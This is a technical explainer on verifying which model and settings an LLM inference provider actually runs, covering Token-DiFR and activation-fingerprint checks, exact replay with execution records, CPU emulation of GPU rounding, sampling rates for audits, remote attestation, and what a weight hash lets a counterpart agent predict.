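Neither a seed nor a provider's fingerprint identifies the weights. Anyone who has the weight file can recompute its hash, but only the provider knows what its fingerprint stands for. Batch effects can also change the output while the fingerprint stays the same. Even without rounding, the same seed can give different text at two providers, because their engines may turn it into different random numbers.

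Knowing the seed helps a customer much more when the provider and the customer use the same sampling algorithm. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues with the same algorithm, more than 98% of tokens matched between the provider's run and a trusted copy, so a customer can check an answer by rerunning the model.

### A procedure for customers

1. **Fix the visible settings.** Specify the exact model version, provider, system prompt, date, temperature, top-p, penalties, reasoning mode and maximum length. Turn off automatic switching between providers. Compare answers at temperatures 0 and 1 to see whether the temperature setting works, and check the number of input tokens that each API reports. If one provider counts many more for the same prompt, it may be adding a system prompt.

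2. **Measure the provider against itself.** Send every prompt in two rounds, spread over different times of day, and compare the rounds. This shows how much the results vary because of sampling, rounding, server load and differences between the provider's own machines. For a benchmark of 500 questions and a model that gets about 80% right, the binomial formula gives a typical difference of up to 2.5 points between two independent runs.

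3. **Measure the provider against a reference.** Run the published weights on a rented GPU, or use the developer's API, with the same prompts and number of answers. The developer's API is easier, but it may have its own penalties or hidden processing. Run the reference twice too, if possible on two GPU types, and alternate requests between the services so that both face the same conditions.

4. **Judge the second difference by the first.** If two runs of the provider score 79% and 81%, a reference score of 82% is no reason for concern, but 92% is. The same rule applies to the distance in Model Equality Testing or to Moonshot's F1. If the provider differs greatly from itself, the customer needs more answers or should look for a fault that affects only some servers.

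5. **Look for the cause.** Some providers offer a completion interface that skips the chat template. The customer can apply the official template locally and send the finished prompt there. In the vLLM case, this removed most of the failures and showed that the template was at fault. If the difference remains, the customer can check the sampling settings and ask the provider about its number formats for weights and attention.

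## Checking a claimed output by running the model again

Tests that use only a provider's text need many answers and can't show whether one particular answer came from the claimed model. A verifier who holds the weights can check a single answer by running the model on it. The verifier might be a customer of an open-weight service, a company auditing its own servers, or an inspector under an international agreement.

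The verifier can allow for small rounding differences, or reproduce the provider's rounding and require every bit to match. Allowing for differences requires little from the provider and works well for detecting faults that affect many answers. Exact matching requires a detailed record of how the provider ran the model, but it can find a few false records among thousands of genuine ones.

### Comparing tokens drawn with the same seed

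DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", is a tolerant check by Karvonen and colleagues. Its main version, Token-DiFR, relies on the seeded Gumbel noise described earlier for SGLang, which vLLM and many other engines also use for sampling. The engine picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. A verifier with the same seed and sampling code can regenerate the noise. Given the prompt, the seed and the tokens so far, one token has the highest total, so the provider can justify a different token only by a rounding difference.

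The check works as follows:

1. The provider returns an answer, and the verifier knows the seed and sampling settings.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the whole answer through the model in a single prefill pass, which gives the logits at every position.
3. At each position, the verifier adds the same noise and finds the token with the highest total.
4. The score for that position is the verifier's highest total minus the total of the provider's token. It is 0 if the two tokens are the same.
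5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

In the customer-support example from earlier, T = 1 and the logits are 2.5 for `lookup_order`, 1.35 for `escalate_case` and 1.0 for `ask_clarify`. If the seed gives noise of 0.3, 1.4 and 0.2, the totals are 2.8, 2.75 and 1.2, so the verifier expects `lookup_order`. If the provider returned `escalate_case`, the score is 0.05, which BF16 rounding could easily explain. If it returned `ask_clarify`, the score is 1.6, which rounding is very unlikely to explain.

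Step 2 takes little compute time because prefill has three to five times the throughput of decoding, according to Karvonen and colleagues. The step also uses teacher forcing, so one changed token doesn't make all the later ones look wrong.

Some tokens have no finite score because the verifier's top-k or top-p filter excludes them. Karvonen and colleagues cap these and other extreme scores so that a few outliers don't dominate the average. A well-chosen cap can reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

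### Setting the tolerance

To set the threshold, the verifier has to know how much honest set-ups differ. Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts each, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The reference was vLLM in BF16 on an H200 GPU. The honest variants used A100s, four-way tensor parallelism or Hugging Face Transformers instead. The researchers also ran versions with deliberate faults, then trained simple classifiers on half the tokens and tested them on the other half.

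In some set-ups, the match rate is lower than the figure of more than 98% mentioned earlier. In the detailed results, it is 99% for the two 8-billion-parameter models in every honest set-up, but 97% for Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100 and 95% in Hugging Face Transformers.

The match rate alone is a weak test. With the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens still matched, because at most positions one token is so likely that the noise rarely changes the choice. With 4-bit weights, the rate was 92% to 93%. The match rate also leaves out the size of each mismatch, which is useful information.

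The next table shows detection results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit keys and values | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
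| 300 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.769 |

Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, about the length of one answer. A verifier who can tolerate few false alarms needs more tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, the AUC for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens fell to 0.977, and detection of the small temperature change stayed at chance even with 10,000 tokens.

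Small changes are hard to detect here partly because honest set-ups differ from one another. When the provider and verifier both used H200s with the same engine and GPU layout, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. Pooling A100 and H200 runs widened the range of honest scores enough to hide that change, along with a simulated bug in which the engine picked at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Averaging only the largest scores made the bug detectable with 10,000 tokens.

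Honest runs in Hugging Face Transformers were harder to distinguish from a quantized model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the honest BF16 run had a mean score of 0.06 among tokens that passed the sampling filters, while the 4-bit model in vLLM had 0.05. A verifier that accepts the Hugging Face run as honest therefore can't use the mean score to exclude the 4-bit model. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest group for this model and say that users must decide which differences to accept. Setting the threshold is therefore partly a decision about what the provider may do. To make that decision explicit, they suggest running one reference set-up with a known small change, such as 8-bit keys and values, and flagging anything that diverges more.

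If the provider doesn't share seeds, the verifier can use the average surprisal of the tokens instead. This method needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect faults such as quantization, and a dishonest provider can defeat it more easily. It is still a useful second measure because it detected the temperature change that the pooled Token-DiFR test missed.

At temperature 0, sampling adds no noise, so the verifier needs no seed, but the check covers only requests made at that temperature. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services for Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score fell between the scores of the researchers' own BF16 model and the same model with 8-bit keys and values. Silicon Flow, which advertised 8-bit weights, scored close to the researchers' 8-bit model. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more,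 but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older Llama chat template, which probably explains much of the gap. A high score shows that a provider's specification differs from the reference, but it doesn't show that the provider's answers are worse.

Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding. They expect the approach to extend to it if the server records how it produced each token, such as whether it accepted a guess from the smaller model or drew a replacement.

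### Activation fingerprints

A quantized model usually picks the same token as the original, so tokens are a coarse way to tell the two apart. Their internal vectors differ at every position, so a verifier who can see the vectors needs far less text.

Activation-DiFR compares compressed versions of these vectors. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random projection, a matrix that shortens a vector of 4,096 or more numbers to, say, 8. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between vectors. The provider sends the short vector, called a fingerprint, with the text. The verifier runs the model over the same text, computes its own fingerprint and measures its distance from the provider's.

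On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this check detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 2 tokens, and 8-bit keys and values from 16 tokens. The provider and verifier don't need to use the same sampling seed.

TOPLOC, an earlier method by Ong and colleagues, keeps the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. Its original version used a single threshold for all models, which Karvonen and colleagues say fails to detect small changes such as quantization. With thresholds fitted to each model, TOPLOC detected 4-bit weights well too, but it needed more data than Activation-DiFR. This table gives the bytes per token that each method needed to detect 8-bit keys and values with an AUC of 0.999:

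| Model and GPUs | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, both on H200s | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200s | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on an A100, verifier on an H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

Using different GPU types again made the check harder, increasing the resources needed for Qwen3-30B-A3B by a factor of 26 with Activation-DiFR and 57 with TOPLOC.

A matching fingerprint of either kind shows only that the claimed model produces these activations on this text. It can't show that the model chose the text, because a model produces activations for any text it receives, including text written by a person or another model. In tests with a wrong seed or temperature, Activation-DiFR did no better than chance at low false-alarm rates. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both versions in critical applications, the fingerprint to check the forward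 pass and the tokens to check the sampling.

### Recording enough for an exact repeat

Cankaya designed exact checks for agreements between rival states, in which one side might break the rules whenever it expects to go unnoticed. Any tolerance leaves some variation that the verifier can't explain. Since most inference repeats bit for bit under the same conditions, Cankaya argues that a provider who records the conditions removes that variation altogether. The record must hold:

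- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the quantization format that the server uses
- the GPU layout, separately for prefill and decode
- the versions of CUDA, PyTorch, the attention kernels and the quantization library, and any custom kernels
- the batch size at every forward pass

Only the batch size changes while the server runs, and recording it adds one integer per pass. Passes that mix prefill and decode need the extra details mentioned earlier.

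Cankaya's list covers only rounding. To reproduce the text, the verifier also needs the exact input, the sampling settings and the seed. Verma's list for replaying an answer adds the tokenizer version, the chat template's bytes, the GPU driver, the number format of the keys and values, the stop conditions, and the state of the prefix cache, along with the order of earlier requests. The cache belongs on Cankaya's list too, because caching alone changed many answers in the tests described earlier. Verma warns that even a complete list doesn't guarantee an exact repeat, though it makes a mismatch much easier to diagnose.

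The record should identify the weight file on the server rather than the original it was converted from, because converting a model to fewer bits can round differently on another machine. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined 198 quantized models and found that none came with a record of the compiler, processor architecture and floating-point settings used to make it. Only 19 named the llama.cpp release. When the missing details were supplied, 7 of 8 files for four Qwen models could be recreated bit for bit.

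The verifier doesn't always need the same type of GPU. Cankaya ran Qwen2.5-7B on a 1,134-token prompt ten times on each of seven GPU types, and each type produced exactly the same hidden states every time. Two versions of the H100 and the H200 also matched each other. The A100 matched neither the H100 nor the A40, although the A100 and A40 belong to the same NVIDIA generation.

Replaying on the wrong GPU type can still reveal large changes. Cankaya compared runs on A100s and H100s and divided the difference under mismatched settings by the difference that the hardware alone causes. A ratio near 1 means that the hardware difference hides the change:

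| What differed besides the GPU | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit format (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention kernels | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of GPUs in tensor parallelism | 0.90 | not tested |

An inspector therefore needs an exact replay to determine the batch size, for example to find out whether a server processed requests that its owner didn't report. Even then, the inspector can't infer the batch size from the bits if the kernels are batch-invariant. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose rounding depends on whatever the inspector wants to check.

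An exact check takes more compute per token than Token-DiFR. Ordinary kernels round differently in prefill and decode, so the verifier can't check the whole answer in a single prefill pass and has to repeat the decode steps with the same batch shapes. In Cankaya's tests, the wording of neighboring requests never affected the output, which suggests that dummy text of the right length could replace other customers' prompts. Models with expert capacity limits are an exception, and for these Baker and colleagues recommend replaying whole batches.

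### Emulating a GPU on an ordinary processor

A verifier may not have the provider's GPU type, or may not trust the chips available. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that runs on a CPU and predicts every bit that a GPU would produce. It reproduces four sources of rounding:

- **Tensor cores.** The program follows the grouping and cut-off rules that researchers have measured for each GPU type.
- **Exponentials, reciprocals and square roots.** Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the GPU's special function units and saved the results. The table for exponentials takes 4 GB.
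- **Long sums.** cuBLAS can report which kernel it would use for a given matrix shape. Cankaya collected these choices in a catalog and matched each kernel to one of four reduction orders.
- **Compiler changes.** The program rounds once wherever the compiler has fused a multiplication with an addition.

Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B. Each of the model's layers has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which consists mostly of three large matrix multiplications. For the feed-forward block, the emulator's results matched those of an A100, L40, L40S and H100 bit for bit when the GPUs used CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source matrix kernels. For the attention block at 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. A pass through all 36 layers also matched on an A100, for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens.

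The emulator has to model the same kernel the GPU used. On an L40 with 8,000 tokens, an emulator set up for CUTLASS got 16.7% of the feed-forward block's outputs wrong when the GPU used cuBLAS. With the catalog, the emulator matched cuBLAS on the A100 and L40S at all four lengths tested, from 100 to 4,000 tokens. On the H100 it matched from 250 tokens on, but at 100 tokens 37.9% of the outputs of one multiplication differed. At that length cuBLAS had chosen a kernel from nvjet, a proprietary family whose reduction order Cankaya has not yet worked out.

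The emulator covers only NVIDIA GPUs and dense models. Cankaya expects mixture-of-experts models to need no new kinds of arithmetic, but has not emulated one. No emulator can predict the result of atomic additions, because nobody records their order.

Hawkeye, by Badash and colleagues, provides independent evidence for the part that models tensor cores. Their CPU program reproduces multiplications in FP16, BF16 and an 8-bit format, and it matched the GPU on all of 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. The comparison used small test kernels that call the tensor cores directly, so it didn't cover how cuBLAS divides longer sums. Hawkeye leaves attention and whole models to future work.

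### How many outputs to check

A verifier doesn't have to repeat everything. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k records at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and all k checks miss them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks give 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,200 checks are as good for a billion records as for a million. To reach 95%, the verifier needs about 3/p checks:

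| Share of false records | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

If only one of a billion records is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 0.0003% chance of finding it.

The formula also requires that the provider can't change a record after learning that the verifier has picked it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore has providers commit to their records before the verifier draws the sample. Cankaya proposes storing a hash of one late result, such as the final layer's vector at the last token, rather than every intermediate number, because nearly all of the earlier computation feeds into that result. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing prompts and outputs adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference. They consider confidentiality a bigger problem and suggest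 keeping the data only for days, or letting large customers store their own.

The formula also assumes that a check catches every false record and never flags an honest one. This assumption favors exact checks when false records are rare. Suppose a tolerant check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. In a sample of 3,200 answers, 0.1% of them false, it would raise about 32 false alarms, while only about 3 answers would be false. A stricter threshold for flagging answers would reduce the false alarms but miss more false answers. If the provider uses the wrong weights for every answer, the verifier can combine evidence from thousands of tokens, and the tolerant check works well.

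An exact check avoids false alarms only if the set-up gives the same output every time it runs the same input. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reran a fixed model on a fixed input on a GPU and found that 16 of 20 repeats matched token for token. The paper does not identify the kernel responsible for the four mismatches. On that system, an exact check would have failed an honest provider a fifth of the time. The verifier should confirm that the provider's set-up reproduces its own outputs before anyone treats a mismatch as evidence.

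Cankaya also estimates that checking 3,200 sequences a day, each 6,000 tokens long, takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Three large server processors have the raw speed to do this. Cankaya multiplies that number by at least ten to allow for emulating the GPU's rounding, which gives about 30 processors.

Hawkeye's measured speed suggests that Cankaya's estimate of 30 processors may be optimistic. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 137 billion operations, which took Hawkeye about 50 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. At that speed, the daily check would occupy about 16,000 M4 Pros. The real number should be much lower, because Badash and colleagues have not optimized their program and a large server processor is faster than an M4 Pro. But Cankaya's estimate depends on an emulator far more efficient than Hawkeye. A verifier with the right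 type of GPU doesn't need an emulator.

### EigenAI

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service built on exact checks. The service uses deterministic kernels, so it doesn't have to record the batch size, and it requires everyone in a deployment to use the same GPU architecture.

Each request specifies the model, the software container, the GPU architecture, the driver version, the sampling rule and the seed. The operator runs it, publishes the encrypted request and answer, and signs a receipt with a hash of each. Users can rely on the answer by default, but anyone may challenge it for a limited time. A committee then decrypts the data inside protected hardware, reruns the request and compares the bytes. If fewer than two thirds of the committee get the same bytes, the operator loses a deposit.

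The deposit is meant to make occasional checks sufficient. If an operator gains G by cheating, loses the deposit S when caught, and faces a challenge with probability π, cheating loses money on average when (1 − π)G < πS, or π > G/(G + S). With a gain of $1 and a deposit of $99, this happens when the probability of a challenge exceeds 1%.

Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two separate H100 servers. All 10,000 runs gave matching hashes of the prompt, logits and tokens. No outputs matched between an A100 and an H100, although the logits differed by only about 0.0000001, so a committee with one type of GPU can't check an operator with the other. During testing, they also traced some varying outputs to faulty memory, which they fixed by turning on error correction.

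Alves and colleagues report that determinism adds only 1.8% to response time, far less than most measurements of SGLang's and vLLM's deterministic modes. They used a batch of 8 and an engine based on llama.cpp, so the figure may not hold for a large, busy server. They also varied the batch size by only 20% in either direction, which is a weak test of batch invariance. They work for the company that sells the service, and EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* advertises it with the same figures. An independent test with larger batches would be more convincing.

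### Tolerance or an exact match

Karvonen and colleagues accept that exact checks are simple when the provider and verifier use the same hardware, software and batch-invariant kernels. They expect statistical checks to remain necessary in other cases, because real services mix GPU types, engines and custom kernels, and customers want to compare providers that don't share a set-up. Cankaya replies, in effect, that these differences are a problem only when nobody records them. With a full record, the check becomes pass or fail, and the rounding helps to confirm which hardware and software the provider used.

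Both can be right, because they assume different amounts of cooperation:

| Check | What the provider has to supply | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR at temperature 0 | The text | The greedy answers fit the claimed set-up, within the tolerance |
| Token-DiFR with sampling | The text, the seed and the sampling method | The model and the sampling both fit, within the tolerance |
| Activation fingerprints | The text and up to a few dozen bytes per token | The claimed model gives these activations on this text |
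| Exact replay | A full record of the hardware, software, layout and batches | The computation matches bit for bit |

A customer of a commercial API can get the first of these today, and perhaps the second if the provider uses a public sampling method such as vLLM's. Few customers could get a log of every batch or a copy of a provider's custom kernels. A regulator or treaty inspector could demand both and has more reason to care about rare violations.

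Even with full cooperation, exact replay takes continuing work. One critic on the system overview's LessWrong page points out that every component, including the chip vendor's closed software, has to behave deterministically at the same time, and that any update can silently break the match. The critic accepts that researchers have shown this for one model's inference, but thinks extending it to every job in a large fleet would be a huge engineering task. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. They list six obstacles to repeating inference exactly, from random seeds to hardware errors, and conclude that fairly simple methods can remove each one. The evidence so far supports exact checks for a fixed set-up with tested kernels, but nobody has shown that they work across a large, changing service.

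All of these methods require the weights, so a customer of a closed model can't use them. The provider has to prove something about its own computation instead, and recent proposals for such proofs still allow a tolerance. *IMMACULATE* (2026) calls it infeasible to prove exact execution when the arithmetic varies. Its method has the provider prove how far its logits are from the full-precision model's, then looks for a pattern over many requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that anyone can check on an ordinary processor without learning the weights, but it also accepts numbers within a floating-point tolerance.

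A verifier who has both the weights and the records can combine exact replay with Token-DiFR scoring. If the replay fails, the verifier should first repeat it, since hardware errors are rare but do occur, as Baker and colleagues note. If it fails again, the Token-DiFR score measures the discrepancy. A score within the honest range suggests that the record is missing a detail, such as a library update, but the provider should explain a score like that of a 4-bit model.

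## Deciding what a weight hash lets a counterpart rely on

Exact replay requires a detailed record, but many counterparts will offer only a weight hash. A company buying access to a model, an agent negotiating with another agent, or a data center inspector then has to decide how much to infer from the hash about the other side's behavior.

### One file, many functions

People usually think of a model as a function f(x) that turns an input x into an output. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, argue that a trained model is really a family of very similar functions, one for each kind of hardware. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the inference specification. Let θ stand for the weights and c for everything else in the specification. The weights then define a family of functions, and the output is

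y = f(x; c)

The hash fixes θ, and so the family, but not c. Two parties with matching hashes may therefore be running different members of the same family.

A statement about the counterpart's output follows from the hash only if it is true under every specification the counterpart might be using. "The model names Paris as the capital of France" is probably true under any ordinary specification. "The model accepts an offer of $95" may be true under some and false under others. If the possible specifications are unlimited, almost nothing follows from the hash, because the counterpart can add a hidden system prompt that tells the model to refuse every offer.

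All of this assumes the counterpart is running the hashed file. Anyone can copy the hash of a public model from a web page. Even a counterpart that hands over the weights so the other side can recompute the hash may be running something else on its servers.

### What the hash leaves open

| Part of the specification | Does changing it alter the weight hash? | Size of the effect | How to pin it or give evidence of it |
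|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | Only if the file itself changes | The largest numerical effect, along with quantization | Hash the file the server loads, and record the formats it computes in |
| Tokenizer, chat template, system prompt | No | From nothing to entirely different answers | Hash the template, or record the exact tokens that enter the model |
| Sampling settings and output limit | No | The output limit alone moved one accuracy score from 0.08% to 93.18% | Publish the settings and the seed, and check outputs against them |
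| Inference engine | No | 0.09 to 16.6 points between the best and worst score | Hash the software container, or use remote attestation |
| Attention kernels | No | Different text on 39% to 55% of math problems | Record the library and its version |
| GPU type | No | Different text on 31% to 100% of problems across three GPUs | Name the GPU, and confirm it by exact replay or attestation |
| Number of GPUs and their layout | No | Usually smaller than changing the GPU type | Record the layout, or use kernels that don't depend on it |
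| Batch | No | A different token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps | Use batch-invariant kernels, or log every forward pass |
| Prefix cache | No | Different text on 30% to 52% of math problems | Turn it off, or log its state and the order of requests |

These figures come from different models and tests, so they give only a rough idea of relative size. The output-limit result is from Verma, who ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with the same weights, prompts and scoring rule each time. A limit of 8 tokens cut off every answer, while a limit of 1,024 cut off only 0.2%. Verma also scored one fixed set of answers with three rules for finding the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. A counterpart that quotes a benchmark score next to its weight hash should therefore say how it obtained the score.

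Most parts of c stay the same while a server runs. The counterpart can list them in a file and publish a hash of that file beside the weight hash. The file's hash makes later edits to the list detectable, but it doesn't show that the servers match it. The batch and the cache change between requests, so the counterpart has to log them or choose software whose output doesn't depend on them.

### Three levels of assurance

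A party that has only the hash can expect similar behavior on average if the counterpart runs the file in an ordinary setup. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr give the best evidence for this and its limits in *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026). They ran five models in Hugging Face Transformers and five other engines, with the same GPU, FP16 weights, greedy decoding and one request at a time. They applied the chat template themselves so that no engine could change it.

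On GSM8K, the scores of each of the three Qwen3 models varied by only 0.09 to 0.38 points between engines. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored between 78.2% and 78.5% in four of the six engines, but 73.5% in LMDeploy and 61.9% in Ollama. Ollama is widely used, so a party shouldn't assume that a common set-up gives typical scores. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training varied by 8.9 points between engines, so safety test results from one engine don't fully apply to another.

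A hash is also weak support for choosing between two similar models, because their ranking can change with the inference framework. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, Qwen3-4B scored 35.86% in Transformers and the DeepSeek model scored 33.33%, a difference of five questions. In LMDeploy, Qwen3-4B scored 35.35% and the DeepSeek model scored 35.86%, which put Qwen3-4B one question behind.

If the counterpart adds a specification, the other side can check outputs statistically, for example with the tolerant checks by Karvonen and colleagues. It can then rely on claims about the service as a whole, for instance that it doesn't use 4-bit weights, but not on any particular answer, because rounding within the tolerance can change what the model writes.

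A full execution record lets a party replay an answer exactly and mark it pass or fail. But the record can't be completed until the server has produced the answer, because nobody knows in advance which requests will share the batch. With ordinary kernels, exact replay therefore helps a party check a counterpart's past answers but not predict future ones. To predict an answer exactly, the two sides have to agree beforehand on compatible hardware, the same software and seed, and kernels whose results don't depend on the rest of the batch.

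Verma recommends deciding before a run whether it needs stable averages, stable task results or identical tokens. A researcher reporting a benchmark average can accept considerable variation in individual answers, but an auditor investigating why a model approved a particular payment needs identical tokens.

### What remote attestation adds

Remote attestation can show that an output came from a particular weight file. The operator runs the inference server in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects even from the machine's owner. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes its software and signs the hashes with a key that traces to the chip's manufacturer. A remote party compares the signed hashes with those of software it has inspected.

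*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how to extend this to weights that the owner wants to keep secret. The verifier can read the server's open-source code, and the hardware confirms that the server is running that code. The server hashes the weights it has loaded and adds the hash to the signed evidence. The verifier trusts this hash because it trusts the code that computed it.

Two related designs also cover individual outputs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup, then ties the model, the inputs and the system prompt to each output. *KNOX* (2026) signs a statement that weights with a given hash produced output y from input x in a virtual machine paired with an identified GPU.

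Attestation can therefore establish much of c, including the engine, the template and the sampling settings, if the hardware or the attested server hashes them all. It can also reveal load-time quantization, but only if the verifier reads the code that loads the weights, because the reported hash may match even when this happens.

Two servers running identical attested software can still round differently, and nobody can reconstruct a server's batches and cache unless the server logs them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that attestation doesn't show that a model is accurate or unbiased. Attestation also depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, which a state with detailed knowledge of the processor might be able to subvert. Finally, the program around the model can ignore an attested answer of "accept" and reject the deal.

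A provider's signature on an API response is much weaker evidence. *AEX* (2026), which describes a scheme for such signatures, states that the scheme does not prove which weights or hardware produced the response, or that the provider added no hidden prompt. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that the signer made the statement.

### Predicting a counterpart by running its weights

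Suppose a buyer's agent has the weights of a seller's agent and has checked their hash. Before making an offer, it runs the weights to predict whether the seller's agent will accept. The seller's agent reasons at length before deciding, and its reasoning differs from run to run. Each run independently accepts with probability 0.9.

The simulated run and the real one disagree if exactly one of them accepts, so the prediction is wrong 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. A buyer who ignored the simulation and always predicted "accept" would be wrong only 10% of the time.

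Repeated simulation helps the buyer find the more likely answer. If the buyer runs the weights several times and predicts the majority result, the error falls toward 10%:

| Method | Predictions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 simulated run | 18.0% |
| Majority of 3 runs | 12.2% |
| Majority of 5 runs | 10.7% |
| Majority of 11 runs | 10.0% |
| Exact replay, with c and the seed agreed beforehand | 0% |

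More runs also give a better estimate of the probability. With 100 runs, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points, which may be precise enough to decide whether the offer is worth making. But no number of independent runs can bring the chance of mispredicting the real run below 10%, because the real run's outcome is still uncertain. Exact replay removes that uncertainty only if the seller reveals the seed and the rest of c in advance and then uses them in the real run.

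Assuming independence overstates the error rate if both sides use greedy decoding or share a seed, because their runs then stay identical until rounding changes a token. If a fraction d of the runs diverge before the decision and behave independently afterward, the prediction is wrong with probability 0.18d. For 1,000-token answers on two GPU types, d is roughly 96% in BF16 and 0.09% in FP32, based on the earlier estimates. The buyer would then be wrong about 17% of the time in BF16 and 0.02% in FP32, so higher precision can make prediction much more reliable even when the two sides' computations don't match bit for bit.

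How much a different chain of reasoning matters depends on the task. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model (a set of weights) from an instance (those weights plus the text in the context window). In its experiments, shared reasoning text explained about half of the variance in outputs, and evidence from an instance with different reasoning usually still had some predictive value. The buyer can therefore learn something useful from the weights, but would learn more from the seller's actual reasoning.

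Repeating a simulation can't correct a wrong specification, and it can make the buyer more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the seller has added a private instruction never to accept less than $100, and the buyer simulates an offer of $95 without that instruction. The simulated agent accepts in 90% of runs, but the real agent never accepts. A single run therefore gives the wrong prediction 90% of the time, and taking the majority of 11 runs raises that to more than 99.9%.

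Whether two parties cooperate can also depend on whether one learns the other's actual decision or only its probability. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a game in which Alice can entrust $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Alice loses the $100,000 and Bob gains it. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot first.

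If the simulation reveals what the robot will do, as an exact replay would, the game has an equilibrium in which both sides do better than they would without simulation. If it reveals only the robot's probabilities, as repeated runs would, Bob can lower the chance of cooperation to 100/120, or about 83%. Alice's expected gain is then 0.833 × $20,000 − 0.167 × $100,000, which is zero. She would still be willing to trust the robot after simulating it, but she could never recover the $2,000, so the only equilibrium is for her to walk away.

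Kovařík and colleagues also find that probabilities can be enough if Alice has a safer, less profitable way to trust the robot. If the chance of cooperation fell below about 88%, she would switch to that option and Bob would earn less, so he has a reason to keep it above that level.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study programs that can read each other's source code before they act. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can sustain cooperation, but it defects against a copy with one trivial edit. Trusting a counterpart only if its weight hash matches is fragile in the same way, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash.

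Programs that simulate each other are more robust. If they share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit it to. Without that source, they can't sustain some of the outcomes that programs in general can. In the theory, a program is a deterministic function of its inputs and random numbers. On an ordinary inference server, load-dependent rounding would act like an extra random number that neither side chose or can share.

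### Whether rounding noise is harmless

There is good evidence that rounding hardly affects averages, so a party that knows all this might still ignore it. In Verma's tests, turning prefix caching on or off changed many of the texts but hardly changed accuracy. The Qwen3 models scored almost the same on GSM8K in every engine that Pape and colleagues tried.

Other small changes can matter more than rounding. *Judged in Company* (2026) had language models judge whether texts were harmful and grade answers, with several items in each prompt. Numerical noise alone changed 0.5% to 2.1% of the decisions. Renaming labels or rewording the instruction changed more, with the largest effect ranging from 4.2% to 8.4% depending on the model and task. Regrouping the items into different prompts changed 11% to 22%. Someone who accepts the effects of ordinary rewording has little reason to worry about rounding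 in a large set of judgments.

The evidence is thinner for some causes than for others. Caching is the only cause for which Verma repeatedly compared accuracy on the same questions. Attention backends had one clean comparison, in which Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with one backend and 92.6% with the other. Verma does not conclude that the two are equally good.

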